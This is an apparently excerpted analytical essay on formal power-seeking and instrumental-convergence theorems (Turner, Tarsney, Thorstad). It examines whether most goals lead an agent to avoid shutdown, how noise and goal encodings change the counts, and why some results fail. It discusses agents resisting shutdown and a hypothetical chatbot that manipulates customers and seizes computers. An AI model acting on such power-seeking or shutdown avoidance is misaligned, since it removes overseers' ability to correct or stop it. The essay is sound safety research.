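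In the pixel example, it takes four bits to pick one of 16 swaps. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the argument guarantees each of the 16 variants only 1/16 of the original goal's probability, so their guaranteed total only equals the original's. The program also needs a description of the environment to work out which swaps are suitable, and those extra bits lower the guaranteed total further. Shah withdrew his claim. Simple goals might still favour survival, but the counting argument doesn't show that they do.

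## What changes when outcomes depend on chance?

With deterministic observations, relabelling can turn any option into any other, so a larger set of histories always contains a copy of a smaller one. Chance removes this guarantee because each option becomes a lottery, and relabelling can change which outcome gets which probability but not the probabilities themselves. Even a little noise can then make most variants of some goals favour shutting down. The average over many goals is less sensitive to noise, and its bias towards staying on weakens only gradually as the noise increases.

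### Relabelling cannot change the odds

Relabelling outcomes cannot turn a lottery with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 into one with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so neither is a copy of the other. This problem also affects the results of Turner and colleagues, whose Markov decision processes allow stochastic transitions. They describe the symmetries needed for their results at every discount rate as "hard-to-satisfy", and acknowledge that irregular randomness in the transitions can also make their theorem about long-run averages hard to apply. They leave the case where sets of options are only "almost similar" for future work.

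Chance is less of a problem for the theorems when it works the same way everywhere. Turner and colleagues point out that many environments consist of similar parts, and give the example of a robot that moves without error between three rooms with the same layout. If its wheels slipped on one move in twenty in every room, you could still match each lottery in one room with a lottery in another by swapping the names of the rooms. The match would fail if only one room had a slippery floor.

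### A shutdown choice with noise

The following example and its arithmetic are illustrative and don't come from Turner or Tarsney. In the six-row table, shutting down leads to outcome 1, and staying on lets the agent choose between outcomes 2 and 3. Suppose the choice between 2 and 3 fails with probability ε, which is at most 1/2, and gives the agent the other outcome instead.

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
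|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on and aim for 2 | 0 | 1−ε | ε |
| Stay on and aim for 3 | 0 | ε | 1−ε |

If ε is above zero, no relabelling turns the first row into either of the others. Neither action's set of lotteries contains a copy of the other's, so the argument from copies doesn't apply.

We can still count the variants directly. Call the three values a, b and c, in falling order:

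- If outcome 1 has the highest value, a, the agent shuts down, because no mixture of b and c is worth as much. This covers two variants.
- If outcome 1 has the lowest value, c, the agent stays on. This covers another two.
- If outcome 1 has the middle value, b, the agent compares b with a gamble that yields a with probability 1−ε and c with probability ε. It stays on if (1−ε)a + εc is greater than b.

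Rearranging the last condition gives

$$\varepsilon < \frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

Staying on is better under four of the six variants when ε is below this threshold, but under only two when it is above. At the threshold, each action is better under two variants, and the two actions tie under the other two.

With the values 10, 5 and 0, the threshold is 0.5, and noise below that level leaves the four-to-two majority intact. With 10, 9 and 0, the threshold is 0.1. If the choice fails one time in five, an agent that values shutdown at 9 can get only 8 on average by staying on, so shutting down is better in four of the six variants.

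However small the noise, some goal has a second-best outcome so close in value to its best that the noise makes most of the goal's variants favor shutdown over staying on. For example, with the values 10, 10 and 0, shutting down and staying on tie in two of the three variants when there is no noise. Any noise makes shutdown better in both, because shutting down guarantees 10 while staying on risks getting 0.

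So the claim that most variants of *every* utility function favour staying on is false for any ε above zero. The opposite claim is also false, because a goal with values 10, 0 and 0 favours staying on in two of its three variants at every noise level.

The average tells a different story. Suppose we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Outcome 1 is then equally likely to have the highest, middle or lowest value. When it has the middle value, that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so the agent stays on with probability 1−ε. Overall,

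$$\text{chance of staying on} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{3} = \frac{2-\varepsilon}{3}$$

| Chance of failure, ε | Second-best value needed to reverse the majority (best 10, worst 0) | Chance of staying on, uniform utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 66.7% |
| 0.01 | Above 9.9 | 66.3% |
| 0.1 | Above 9 | 63.3% |
| 0.25 | Above 7.5 | 58.3% |
| 0.5 | Above 5 | 50.0% |

The curve depends on the distribution, but the chance of staying on lies between one third and two thirds as long as relabelling the outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged and ties have probability zero. The agent always stays on when outcome 1 is worst and always shuts down when outcome 1 is best, and each of these cases has probability one third.

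The universal claim still fails when survival offers many more options than death. In the pixel example, 16 histories are possible after survival and one after death. Suppose the surviving agent can aim for any of the 16, but with probability ε gets one of the other 15 at random. Suppose also that a goal assigns 0 to one of the 17 histories and 10 to the rest. In 16 of the goal's 17 variants, only a survivor can reach the history worth 0. Death is better under those 16 variants because it guarantees 10, while survival always carries some risk of 0. Without noise, the survivor could avoid the bad history, and survival and death would be equally good under all 16.

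With independent uniform utilities, though, the chance of preferring survival in this example is (16−8ε)/17. It falls from 94.1% without noise to 89.4% when one attempt in ten fails. In the extreme case, death is preferred only very slightly. At ε = 0.01, death is worth 10 and the survivor's best option is worth 9.993. A perfect maximiser acts on that difference, but a real system might not detect it.

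This suggests handling sets that almost match by bounding the effect of noise. When a choice fails with probability ε, its value changes by at most ε times the gap between the best and worst outcomes. If staying on is better under a goal by more than that amount without noise, it is still better with noise, so the preferred option can change only for goals under which the options were nearly equal in value.

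How reassuring this is depends on how common such goals are. The deterministic theorem covers every utility function, so it applies whether or not an agent's second-best outcome is nearly as good as its best. When outcomes are uncertain, the prediction may depend on how close in value those two outcomes are.

### Noise on the shutdown side

Chance in the outcome of shutdown has a different effect. Suppose that after shutdown the engineers either scrap the machine (outcome 1) or store it (outcome 4), each with probability 1/2. If the machine stays on, it can bring about outcome 2 or outcome 3 with certainty.

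The machine could toss a coin to choose between the two certain outcomes, which would give it a 50/50 lottery over outcomes 2 and 3. Swapping 1 with 2 and 4 with 3 turns the shutdown lottery into this one. Staying on therefore offers a relabeled copy of the shutdown lottery, so at least half of the variants of every utility function rank staying on at least as high as shutting down.

A mixture of two options is never worth more than the better of them, so a maximiser never needs to choose at random. Adding every possible mixture to a set therefore doesn't change the set's value to a maximiser, and we can include the mixtures when we look for a copy.

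This can also work when both shutdown and the machine's choices have uncertain results. Suppose shutdown leads to outcome 1 with probability 1−δ and outcome 4 with probability δ, while a running machine's choice between 2 and 3 fails with probability ε. By randomizing between its two choices, the machine can give outcome 2 any probability from ε to 1−ε. If δ is at least ε and at most 1/2, one of these mixtures has the same probabilities as the shutdown lottery. If δ is smaller than ε, none does, because randomizing between unreliable choices can't make the result more reliable. Using a different model, Gallow similarly found that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance.

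Whether shutdown or staying on is noisier depends partly on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include only what the machine's own camera shows, shutdown may be highly predictable. If they include everything that happens in the world, shutdown leaves the future to people whose decisions the machine may find hard to predict, while staying on would let it influence some of them. The same machine could face the less favourable case under one description and the more favourable case under the other.

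### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney built chance into his model from the start. An agent moves through a finite decision tree, picking a branch at each choice point, while the branches at each chance point occur with known probabilities. Every path ends in an outcome.

A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice point it might reach, and may involve randomising. Each strategy yields a lottery over outcomes. Tarsney compares positions in the tree by the set of lotteries the agent can get from each, including all mixtures. Because the tree is finite, each set contains a best lottery for any goal.

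A "random agent" in this model maximises expected utility, tosses a fair coin when two options are equally good, and expects its goals to stay the same. Its utility function assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1 and comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- *Symmetry:* All permuted variants of a utility function are equally likely.
- *Regularity:* The distribution doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions, however small, as long as the region has some volume.
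- *Non-uniformity:* There is zero probability that the agent values every outcome equally. Tarsney thinks a system like that would hardly count as an agent.

These conditions don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent or uniformly distributed. A distribution can put 99.9% of its probability very close to the permuted variants of a single utility function and still meet all three. Tarsney's results have to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions, which is about as demanding as Turner's requirement that a result hold for every utility function.

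Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose a ranking places one position above another, and a random agent must choose between them. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent always chooses the higher position with probability 1.

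He tests four rankings, each a different way of saying that a more powerful agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

| Ranking | What the more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the other set, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the other set, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute |
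| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled version of the other set, and at least one more lottery | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled version of the other set, with room to adjust each lottery in any direction | Strict |

The results in the last two rows need a restriction that Tarsney's definitions omit: the relabelling must consist of swaps.

### Positions that offer everything another does

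When the more powerful position offers every outcome the other does, it is never worse, but some agents gain nothing from it. Suppose one position offers only outcome 1 and another offers outcomes 1 and 2. An agent that prefers outcome 2 chooses the second position, while an agent that prefers outcome 1 is indifferent and tosses a coin. If ties between the outcomes have zero probability, agents choose the second position three quarters of the time.

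The general proof has to show that the extra lottery is not useless. If a lottery lies outside the set that the weaker position offers, it isn't a mixture of lotteries in that set. The hyperplane separation theorem, a standard result in geometry, then guarantees that some utility function ranks the extra lottery above everything in the set. Slightly different functions rank it there too, so regularity gives such goals a positive probability. Agents with these goals choose the stronger position, and the rest either choose it too or toss a coin, so the stronger position is more likely to be chosen overall.

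Interiority is more demanding. It requires that the agent, from the more powerful position, can take any lottery in the weaker set and shift a little probability between any two outcomes. For example, one position might give all three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while another lets the agent raise any one of them to 0.4 and lower the other two to 0.3. If the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, the first position is worth 5 and the second is worth 5.5. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes can move some probability from a worse one to a better one, so it strictly prefers the second position.

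The agent with the values 10, 5 and 0 would also accept some risk to reach the second position. If the attempt fails with probability p, and failure leaves the agent with an outcome worth 0, the agent will try when 5.5(1−p) is greater than 5, that is, when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. Tarsney makes the general point that under interiority a random agent is, with probability 1, willing to run some sufficiently small risk for more power, while under inclusion alone only some agents are.

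Absolute convergence requires chance in the weaker position. If one outcome is certain, every other outcome has a probability of zero, which no agent can lower. Shutdown in the six-row table and death in the pixel example both lead to a certain outcome, so interiority cannot hold in either case. Chance can therefore strengthen a result as well as weaken it.

Tarsney thinks these two rankings capture some familiar instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has no choices left, so only one lottery is available to it. A surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options. If so, survival ranks above death by inclusion, and usually by interiority too.

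Tarsney admits that this takes some idealisation, and much depends on it. In the six-row table, an agent that stays on cannot bring about outcome 1, so inclusion does not hold. Whether an idle machine and a destroyed one lead to the same outcome depends on the agent's goal. They may be equivalent for an agent that only wants to calculate pi, but not for one that wants to be switched off or one that cares how its engineers respond to a machine that refuses to stop.

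Chance also matters for acquiring information, where the argument is stronger. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and an agent may open only one. Its chance of winning is 1/2 whichever box it opens. If it can look inside both boxes first, it can guarantee that it wins or that it loses, and by randomizing between these plans it can produce any chance in between. The original 1/2 lies inside this range, so every agent that wants to get the prize or to avoid it prefers to look.

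In general, an agent can ignore new information, so free information never removes a lottery from the set. Tarsney relates this to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. In Turner's deterministic model, the agent can already predict all its observations, so it has no incentive to gather information. Tarsney also suggests that money, energy and computing power can increase power in the sense of interiority, but he calls that connection more tenuous.

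These results may look too easy. Gallow had warned that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, its instrumental value follows from the definition. Tarsney accepts that his results on inclusion and interiority are elementary, and that real choices rarely if ever satisfy either condition. He compares them to Good's theorem, which is informative even though real information is almost never free. This is a reasonable defence of an idealised model, but anyone applying the results to an actual choice still has to show that the choice comes close to the ideal.

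### Positions that offer a relabelled version

Permuted inclusion only requires the more powerful position to offer a set of lotteries with the same shape as the other position's, as in Turner's argument from copies. The outcomes can differ, so the condition covers many more choices, but the conclusion is weaker.

Tarsney gives an example in which the extra lottery makes no difference. If the agent goes up, it gets outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries:

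| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery reached by going up into the first lottery reached by going down, so going down offers a copy of what going up offers, plus an extra lottery. But all three lotteries give outcome 3 the same probability. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down. By symmetry, these two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery only helps agents that would have gone down without it.

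Another problem with Tarsney's definition is that it allows any relabelling of outcomes, including some that don't preserve even weak convergence. For example, moving each probability in the lottery (0, 0.4, 0.6) one place to the right, and the last one to the front, gives the lottery (0.6, 0, 0.4). Permuted inclusion therefore ranks the two as equally powerful, so weak convergence would require a random agent to choose them equally often.

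Now take a goal that gives one outcome the value 10 and the others 0:

| Valued outcome | Value of (0, 0.4, 0.6) | Value of (0.6, 0, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Outcome 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Outcome 3 | 6 | 4 |

Two of the three variants favour the first lottery. If the distribution of goals puts nearly all its probability near these three variants, a random agent chooses the first lottery about two thirds of the time. Tarsney's result on permuted inclusion is therefore false as he states it.

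Moving the probabilities one more place gives a third lottery, (0.4, 0.6, 0). For goals of this kind, the first lottery beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two of the three variants.

Using only swaps fixes the problem. Repeating a swap undoes it, so you can pair each goal that favours one lottery with a goal that favours the other. Turner and colleagues' definition of a copy already includes this restriction. With the same restriction, Tarsney's result holds, and so does his result on permuted interiority, whose proof relies on it. His examples all use swaps, so the problem doesn't affect them.

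Turner and colleagues give a related warning in a footnote. Their theorems compare positions two at a time, and the variants of a goal that fit one comparison may not be the ones that fit another. Even if most goals favour B over A and most favour C over B, it doesn't follow that most goals rank C above B and B above A.

Permuted interiority restores strict convergence by requiring some room around the copied lotteries. Tarsney uses a choice between two positions to try to show that this convergence isn't absolute. One position offers outcome 1 or outcome 2 for certain, and the other leads to a 50/50 lottery over outcomes 3 and 4. But the example doesn't satisfy his definition of permuted interiority. In the first position, the agent can't shift any probability to outcome 3 or 4, so its available lotteries all lie on a line. A line has no interior in the tetrahedron of lotteries over all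 four outcomes.

When outcomes depend on chance, convergence on the more powerful action isn't absolute. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One action leads to the lottery (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the other gives the agent a choice between (0.3, 0.55, 0.15), (0.15, 0.7, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.55, 0.3). The mixtures of these three lotteries fill a triangle centred on (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which is the first action's lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. The second action is therefore more powerful by permuted interiority. But an agent that values only outcome 1 takes the first action, because it gives a 60% chance of that outcome and the second gives at most 30%.

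The same triangle shows why convergence is strict. If an agent values outcomes 1 and 2 at 10 and outcome 3 at 0, the first action's lottery and its swapped version are both worth 8, so the agent is indifferent between them. But the triangle also contains lotteries near the swapped version that make outcome 3 less likely, which lets the agent get 8.5. Even an agent that slightly prefers outcome 1, with values of 10, 9 and 0, gets 7.95 from the triangle and only 7.8 from the first action. Regularity ensures that a random agent has some chance of having values like these, which breaks the tie between the goals that a swap pairs.

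### Some positions cannot be ranked

Each of the four rankings leaves many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable. If a ranking covers every pair, some distribution that meets his three conditions will make a random agent more likely to choose the lower-ranked position.

The proof compares two positions from which an agent can influence a lottery. In the first, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, but can't eliminate any. With three outcomes, the first position offers the probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) in any order, and the second offers (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) in any order.

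| Values of the three outcomes | Eliminate the worst | Favour the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 6 |

Tarsney calls an agent with the top row's values "easy to please". It likes most outcomes and mainly wants protection against the bad one. An agent with the bottom row's values is "hard to please" and wants the best chance of the one outcome it likes. Both positions treat all outcomes alike, so relabelling the outcomes in a goal doesn't change which position the agent prefers. An agent with any variant of the easy-to-please goal chooses elimination, and an agent with any variant of the hard-to-please goal chooses the other position.

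A distribution limited to these two kinds of goal would violate regularity, because it would leave out all the others. But a distribution can give every other goal a tiny share of the probability and still make a random agent almost certain to choose whichever of the two positions the distribution is built to favor. So we can't determine which position the agent is more likely to choose if we know only that the distribution is symmetric, regular and non-uniform.

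A numerical measure of power can't solve this problem. Tarsney considers a measure that takes the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes and averages it over all sets. In the three-outcome case, this average is 0.6875 for elimination and 0.65 for the other position, but hard-to-please agents still choose the other position. The idea behind POWER is to average the best expected utility available to the agent over a distribution of goals. With independent uniform utilities, this average is also higher for elimination, at 0.625 compared with 0.6. POWER ranks every pair of positions, but only after someone chooses the distribution, and one dominated by hard-to-please agents would reverse the order.

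The noisy shutdown choice is an even simpler case of the same problem. Without noise, permuted inclusion would rank staying on above shutting down, but for any ε above zero, none of the four rankings applies. A random agent stays on about a third of the time if nearly all goals resemble 10, 10 and 0, and about two thirds of the time if nearly all resemble 10, 0 and 0.

So predicting what an agent will do sometimes requires knowing something about how its goals arose, such as whether it would find most futures nearly as good as the best one. Tarsney thinks this matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-total control, because almost any goal would favour such control.

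He also doesn't think safety depends on an exact figure. In his view, a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He is more interested in how likely such an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would have serious consequences. Answering that requires a well-founded distribution of goals, and he leaves finding one to future research.

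## How much depends on what the goals are about?

Tarsney's easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents choose differently because they value the same outcomes differently. Agents can also differ in what they treat as an outcome. In his 2021 post, Turner compared three kinds of goal in one deterministic environment. Almost all variants favour survival when goals are about everything the agent sees, and a smaller majority do when goals are about the state it ends up in. When goals are also about what the agent does, no majority favours survival.

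### One world, three kinds of goal

In the four-pixel webcam world, flipping pixel 1 first means death. With Turner's 50 steps instead of three, an agent that flips pixel 2 first can produce 4⁴⁹ observation histories, or about 3.2 × 10²⁹. So for any goal about histories, at most about one variant in 3.2 × 10²⁹ strictly favours death.

For the second kind of goal, Turner describes the same world as a Markov decision process. Each state records the picture, the time and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its final state forever and maximises its average reward per step, so only the final state's reward matters. A dead agent always ends in the same state. Turner gives a surviving agent 16 possible final states, one for each way of colouring four pixels black or white, and concludes that at least 16/17 of the variants of any reward function favour survival.

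That count is too high because the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so after 50 steps the picture always differs from the original in an even number of pixels. One picture differs in none, six differ in two, and one differs in all four, so a surviving agent can reach only eight pictures. This lowers the bound from 16/17 (94.1%) to 8/9 (88.9%). With a fifth action that flipped nothing, the agent could reach all 16 pictures, and Turner's figure would hold.

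The corrected numbers still support his main point, which is that longer episodes keep adding histories but soon stop adding final states:

| Free steps | Survivor's histories | Survivor's final states | Share preferring survival, goals about histories | Share preferring survival, goals about states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 16/17 | 7/8 |
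| 3 | 64 | 8 | 64/65 | 8/9 |
| 49 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 8 | Almost 1 | 8/9 |

As before, the shares are lower bounds. They compare flipping pixel 2 first with flipping pixel 1 first, and they include cases where the agent is indifferent between the two. Whether an agent starts with pixel 2, 3 or 4, it can reach the same eight final states after 50 steps, so a farsighted reward-maximiser doesn't care which of the three it flips first, whereas an agent with a goal about histories usually does.

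Turner calls convergence "exponentially weaker" for reward functions in this example. He suggests that giving AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, a random history-based goal might be far more dangerous than giving an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function. The counts support this only weakly. With four pixels, the guaranteed share of goals that favour survival rises from 89% to nearly 100%. With Turner's larger picture of 100 × 100 pixels, a survivor can reach about 10¹³³ final pictures and produce 10¹⁹⁶ histories. The share is so close to 1 with either number that the type of goal hardly matters.

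### Why a reshuffled sum of rewards is rarely a sum of rewards

The stronger bound for histories also applies to the utility functions of reward-maximisers, because a discounted sum of rewards assigns a number to every observation history. However, most of the variants that the bound counts are goals that no reward function can express.

Suppose an agent sees a red or green light on each of two steps. Red has a reward of 1 and green 0, and the second step counts half as much as the first. The table shows the value of each history and what happens when we swap the top two values.

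| History | Original value | Value after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 1.5 | 1 |
| Red, green | 1 | 1.5 |
| Green, red | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Green, green | 0 | 0 |

In any discounted sum, the values of red-red and green-green must add up to the same total as the values of red-green and green-red, because each pair of histories contains one red and one green light at each step. With the original values, both totals are 1.5. After the swap the totals are 1 and 2, so no choice of rewards and discount rate produces these values. The new goal is to see red and then green, and an agent that adds up rewards for single observations can't have a goal about order like this.

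There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four histories. Only two, the original and the version that swaps red and green throughout, are discounted sums with a discount rate between 0 and 1.

Anyone who knows that an agent maximises discounted reward should swap rewards between states, as Turner and colleagues do, so that every variant is still a reward function. However, this leaves fewer outcomes to count and brings back the problem of matching the timing of different routes.

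### Why the majority disappears when actions count

Turner's third kind of goal assigns a value to the complete record of what the agent does and sees. A three-step episode with four buttons has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such records. Each first move, even the fatal one, leads to 16 of them. A dead agent sees the same frozen picture whatever it presses, but because the record includes its presses, pressing 3 and then 4 is now a different outcome from pressing 4 and then 3.

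We can compare pixel 1 with pixel 2 by pairing each sequence that starts with pixel 1 with the one that starts with pixel 2 and continues in the same way, so 1-3-4 goes with 2-3-4. Suppose we swap the values within all 16 pairs. If the best sequence began with pixel 1 before the swap, an equally good one begins with pixel 2 afterwards, and every sequence that begins with pixel 1 is worse. Repeating the swap undoes it, so the variants that strictly favour pixel 1 match one-to-one with those that strictly favour pixel 2. This holds for any number of steps.

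If the 64 sequences have independent, uniformly distributed values, each is equally likely to be the best, so Turner expects optimal behaviour to look like "random twitching". Rohin Shah had earlier pointed out that you can describe a constantly twitching robot as maximising a goal of this kind, one that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to everything else. Turner expected no interesting convergence with random observations either, but he did not work out the details.

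If no two records have the same value, each button is the best first move in a quarter of the variants. The tie therefore doesn't mean that agents tend to accept death. An optimal agent avoids pixel 1 in three quarters of the variants, though it avoids pixel 2 just as often.

Turner concluded that convergent incentives come from caring about consequences, whether those are observations or states of the world. As an alternative that focuses on actions, he mentioned approval-directed agents, which choose the actions an overseer would approve of. The tie gives that approach only limited support. This third class also includes goals that don't depend on actions, and variants of those goals that still don't depend on actions favour survival as strongly as before. Letting goals refer to actions adds an enormous number of goals to the count, but it doesn't change what any of the original agents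 would do.

### A blog that nobody reads

A modeller can produce the same tie with ordinary rewards on states by including more information in each state. Turner quotes this objection in *MDPs are not subjective*, and another version of the essay, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, names the critic as ofer, a forum user. In ofer's example, a student writes about every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. Two routes to the same situation now lead to different states because the blogs differ. The map of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every fork, and ofer concludes that POWER is equal everywhere.

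In a finite tree, POWER is equal only for states at the same depth, because fewer choices remain deeper in the tree. But all the states an agent can reach in one step are at the same depth, so ofer's point holds for any choice between actions.

What the goals are about makes a large difference in the three-step pixel world. Without a log of button presses, an agent that survives by flipping pixel 2 first can reach seven final states, while a dead agent can reach one. For a very farsighted agent with independent uniform rewards, POWER is 7/8 after flipping pixel 2 and 1/2 after flipping pixel 1. Adding a log to the state that records every button press, even after death, doesn't affect the pixels, but each first move then leads to 16 final states. POWER becomes 16/17 after either move, and the guaranteed share of goals that favor survival drops from 7/8 to 1/2.

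Turner replied that modellers aren't free to add such a log. Engineers who build an agent decide how to encode its policy's inputs and its possible actions. Those two encodings, together with how the environment behaves, determine the Markov decision process. His example is the claim that the "game over" screen after a ghost catches Pac-Man is secretly an enormous number of different states (5 googolplex). This is a false claim about the encoding. If it were true, engineers could write reward functions that distinguish all those endings, and Turner accepts that optimal policies would then tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

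Another commenter objected that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the design of the agent. Someone could encode Pac-Man with three states, one each for the start, the ghost and living happily ever after, and then survival would have no advantage. Turner answered that he wanted to predict what the agents people build will do, which depends partly on beliefs about how people will build them. He wasn't claiming there is one correct architecture.

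That answer is reasonable, but small details of the encoding can still matter a great deal. Suppose the pixel episode lasts 51 steps instead of 50, and the final states no longer record whether the agent is alive. A survivor can then finish with the same picture as a dead agent or with any of seven other pictures, so death is never strictly better. These two changes reduce the share of variants that strictly favour death from as much as 1/9 to zero.

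Action logs are sometimes realistic. In the discussion of Turner's essay, ofer described a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far, including its own past messages and any it sends after the customer has closed the browser window. Turner agreed that POWER is then constant and that no action is useful for most goals. But ofer thought that a capable enough chatbot, rewarded by the amount of money the customer pays, might manipulate the customer and seize control of other computers. Turner replied that this was a single reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions.

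Turner's reply establishes that the count is a matter of fact once the agent and its environment are specified, but ofer's example shows that this fact may be a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose every final state in the three-step world is worth either 0 or 1. With the log there are 64 final states, and so 2⁶⁴ possible goals, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Only 512 of these don't depend on the log, because without it there are nine final states: eight pictures that a surviving agent can reach and the dead agent's picture. An agent with one of those 512 goals behaves as it would if the log didn't exist. The tie comes from all the other goals, which depend on what an unread blog contains.

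Turner made much the same point in the discussion. Agents with goals carried over from the world without a log still avoid shutdown, but he considered it a strong restriction to require that goals ignore the log. He still expected instrumental convergence in practice, because people usually want to give agents structured goals. ofer wanted to give simpler goals more weight, which might have a similar effect. Both arguments therefore need a premise about which goals are likely, which the theorems don't provide.

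### Dreamland

The blog adds states on both sides of a choice. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers a designer who adds them on only one side. He starts with Turner and colleagues' example of an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. Both rooms offer further choices, so most reward functions favour either room over shutdown.

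Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the options there contain a copy of the options in either room. The theorem then implies that, at every discount rate, at least as many variants favour Dreamland as favour either room.

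We can do the same in the 50-step pixel world by replacing the single dead state with 100 dream states in which the agent can settle. An agent that stays out still has eight possible final states. If all 108 states have different rewards, 100/108 of the variants, or about 93%, favour Dreamland. With a single dead state, 8/9 favoured staying out.

According to Thorstad, defenders of the theorems have two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger isn't durable, because designers can remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can claim that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are nearly identical and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but thinks it gives up the style of argument meant to show that agents avoid shutdown. If an agent treats a thousand dream states like one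 shutdown state, we can't infer much from a model representing shutdown as a single state.

Turner's remarks about Pac-Man suggest how a defender could take the first option. Dreamland has to be a real part of the agent's environment, and the agent's inputs have to distinguish the dream states, so redrawing a diagram can't create it. If engineers did build Dreamland, most reward functions over those states would favour going in. But it wouldn't be a safety measure, because the agent they have trained may not have one of the goals that favour sheep. An agent whose goal is to cure cancer would have no more reason to enter Dreamland than to shut down.

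This reply preserves the worry about shutdown, but the count no longer supports it. If the count is no reason to expect a trained agent to enter Dreamland, it is no reason to expect one to avoid shutdown either. The agent that wants to cure cancer avoids both because it can't cure cancer from either place, and we know that from the content of its goal, without counting any states.

The second option is more defensible than Thorstad allows. An agent can be indifferent between dream states and still care about differences between states outside. If we merge the 100 dream states into one outcome and keep the eight pictures separate, the majority for staying out returns to 8/9. This version of the argument depends on how many outcomes the agent values differently on each side of the choice. An agent with a goal about the outside world will often distinguish between more futures in which it keeps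 running than futures in which it is off or dreaming. This premise is plausible for many goals, but a defender has to argue for it separately, because the number of states in the model doesn't determine how many of them the agent values differently.

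## Why must the sets be finite, and what breaks when a maximum becomes a supremum?

Every count so far has compared finite sets of histories, states or lotteries. In a footnote to his 2021 post, Turner wrote that he didn't think the theorems needed finite sets, but that things get "a lot harder and messier" without them, because a maximum becomes a supremum. A maximum is the highest value that any option reaches, while a supremum is the least upper bound on the values, even if no option reaches it. The numbers 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on have a supremum of 1 but no maximum.

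Turner's hunch is right if there are infinitely many options but finitely many outcomes, because the central inequality still holds, though some stronger results don't. With infinitely many outcomes, counting variants no longer distinguishes a large set from a small one. The examples and arithmetic below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### What has to be finite

Turner claims in his post that the theorems apply to finite sets of lotteries but don't depend on the world being finite. These claims are compatible because an infinite world can still give an agent finitely many outcomes to care about. For example, a webcam with four black-and-white pixels can show 16 pictures, so in three steps it can produce at most 16³ = 4,096 observation histories, even in an infinite universe.

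The outcomes, the options and the horizon can each be finite or infinite. In Turner's model, all three are finite. But a robot might have a dial that it can set to any number between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of getting one outcome instead of another. It then has infinitely many options but only two outcomes.

An infinite horizon doesn't always produce infinitely many options. Turner and colleagues study Markov decision processes that run forever, but they count only policies that always take the same action in the same state. With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 such policies. But if goals assign values to whole histories, an endless episode with two choices at every step has infinitely many outcomes.

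A best option can exist even when there are infinitely many lotteries. For example, Tarsney's agents can choose among infinitely many mixtures of strategies, but one of the finitely many unmixed strategies in their decision tree is always among the best.

### When no option is best

Suppose an agent chooses any positive whole number n, then wins with probability 1−1/n and otherwise loses. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the options are worth 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Whatever number the agent picks, the next one is better. Randomising doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

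Turner and colleagues measure how often one set beats another by comparing their maxima, but here there is no maximum to compare. Measuring how often a set contains an optimal option instead gives a different result from the finite case. No option is optimal under a goal that favours winning, while option 1 is optimal under a goal that favours losing, because it loses for certain. If the two goals are equally likely, the set of all available options contains an optimal one with probability 1/2, whereas in a finite problem that probability is always 1.

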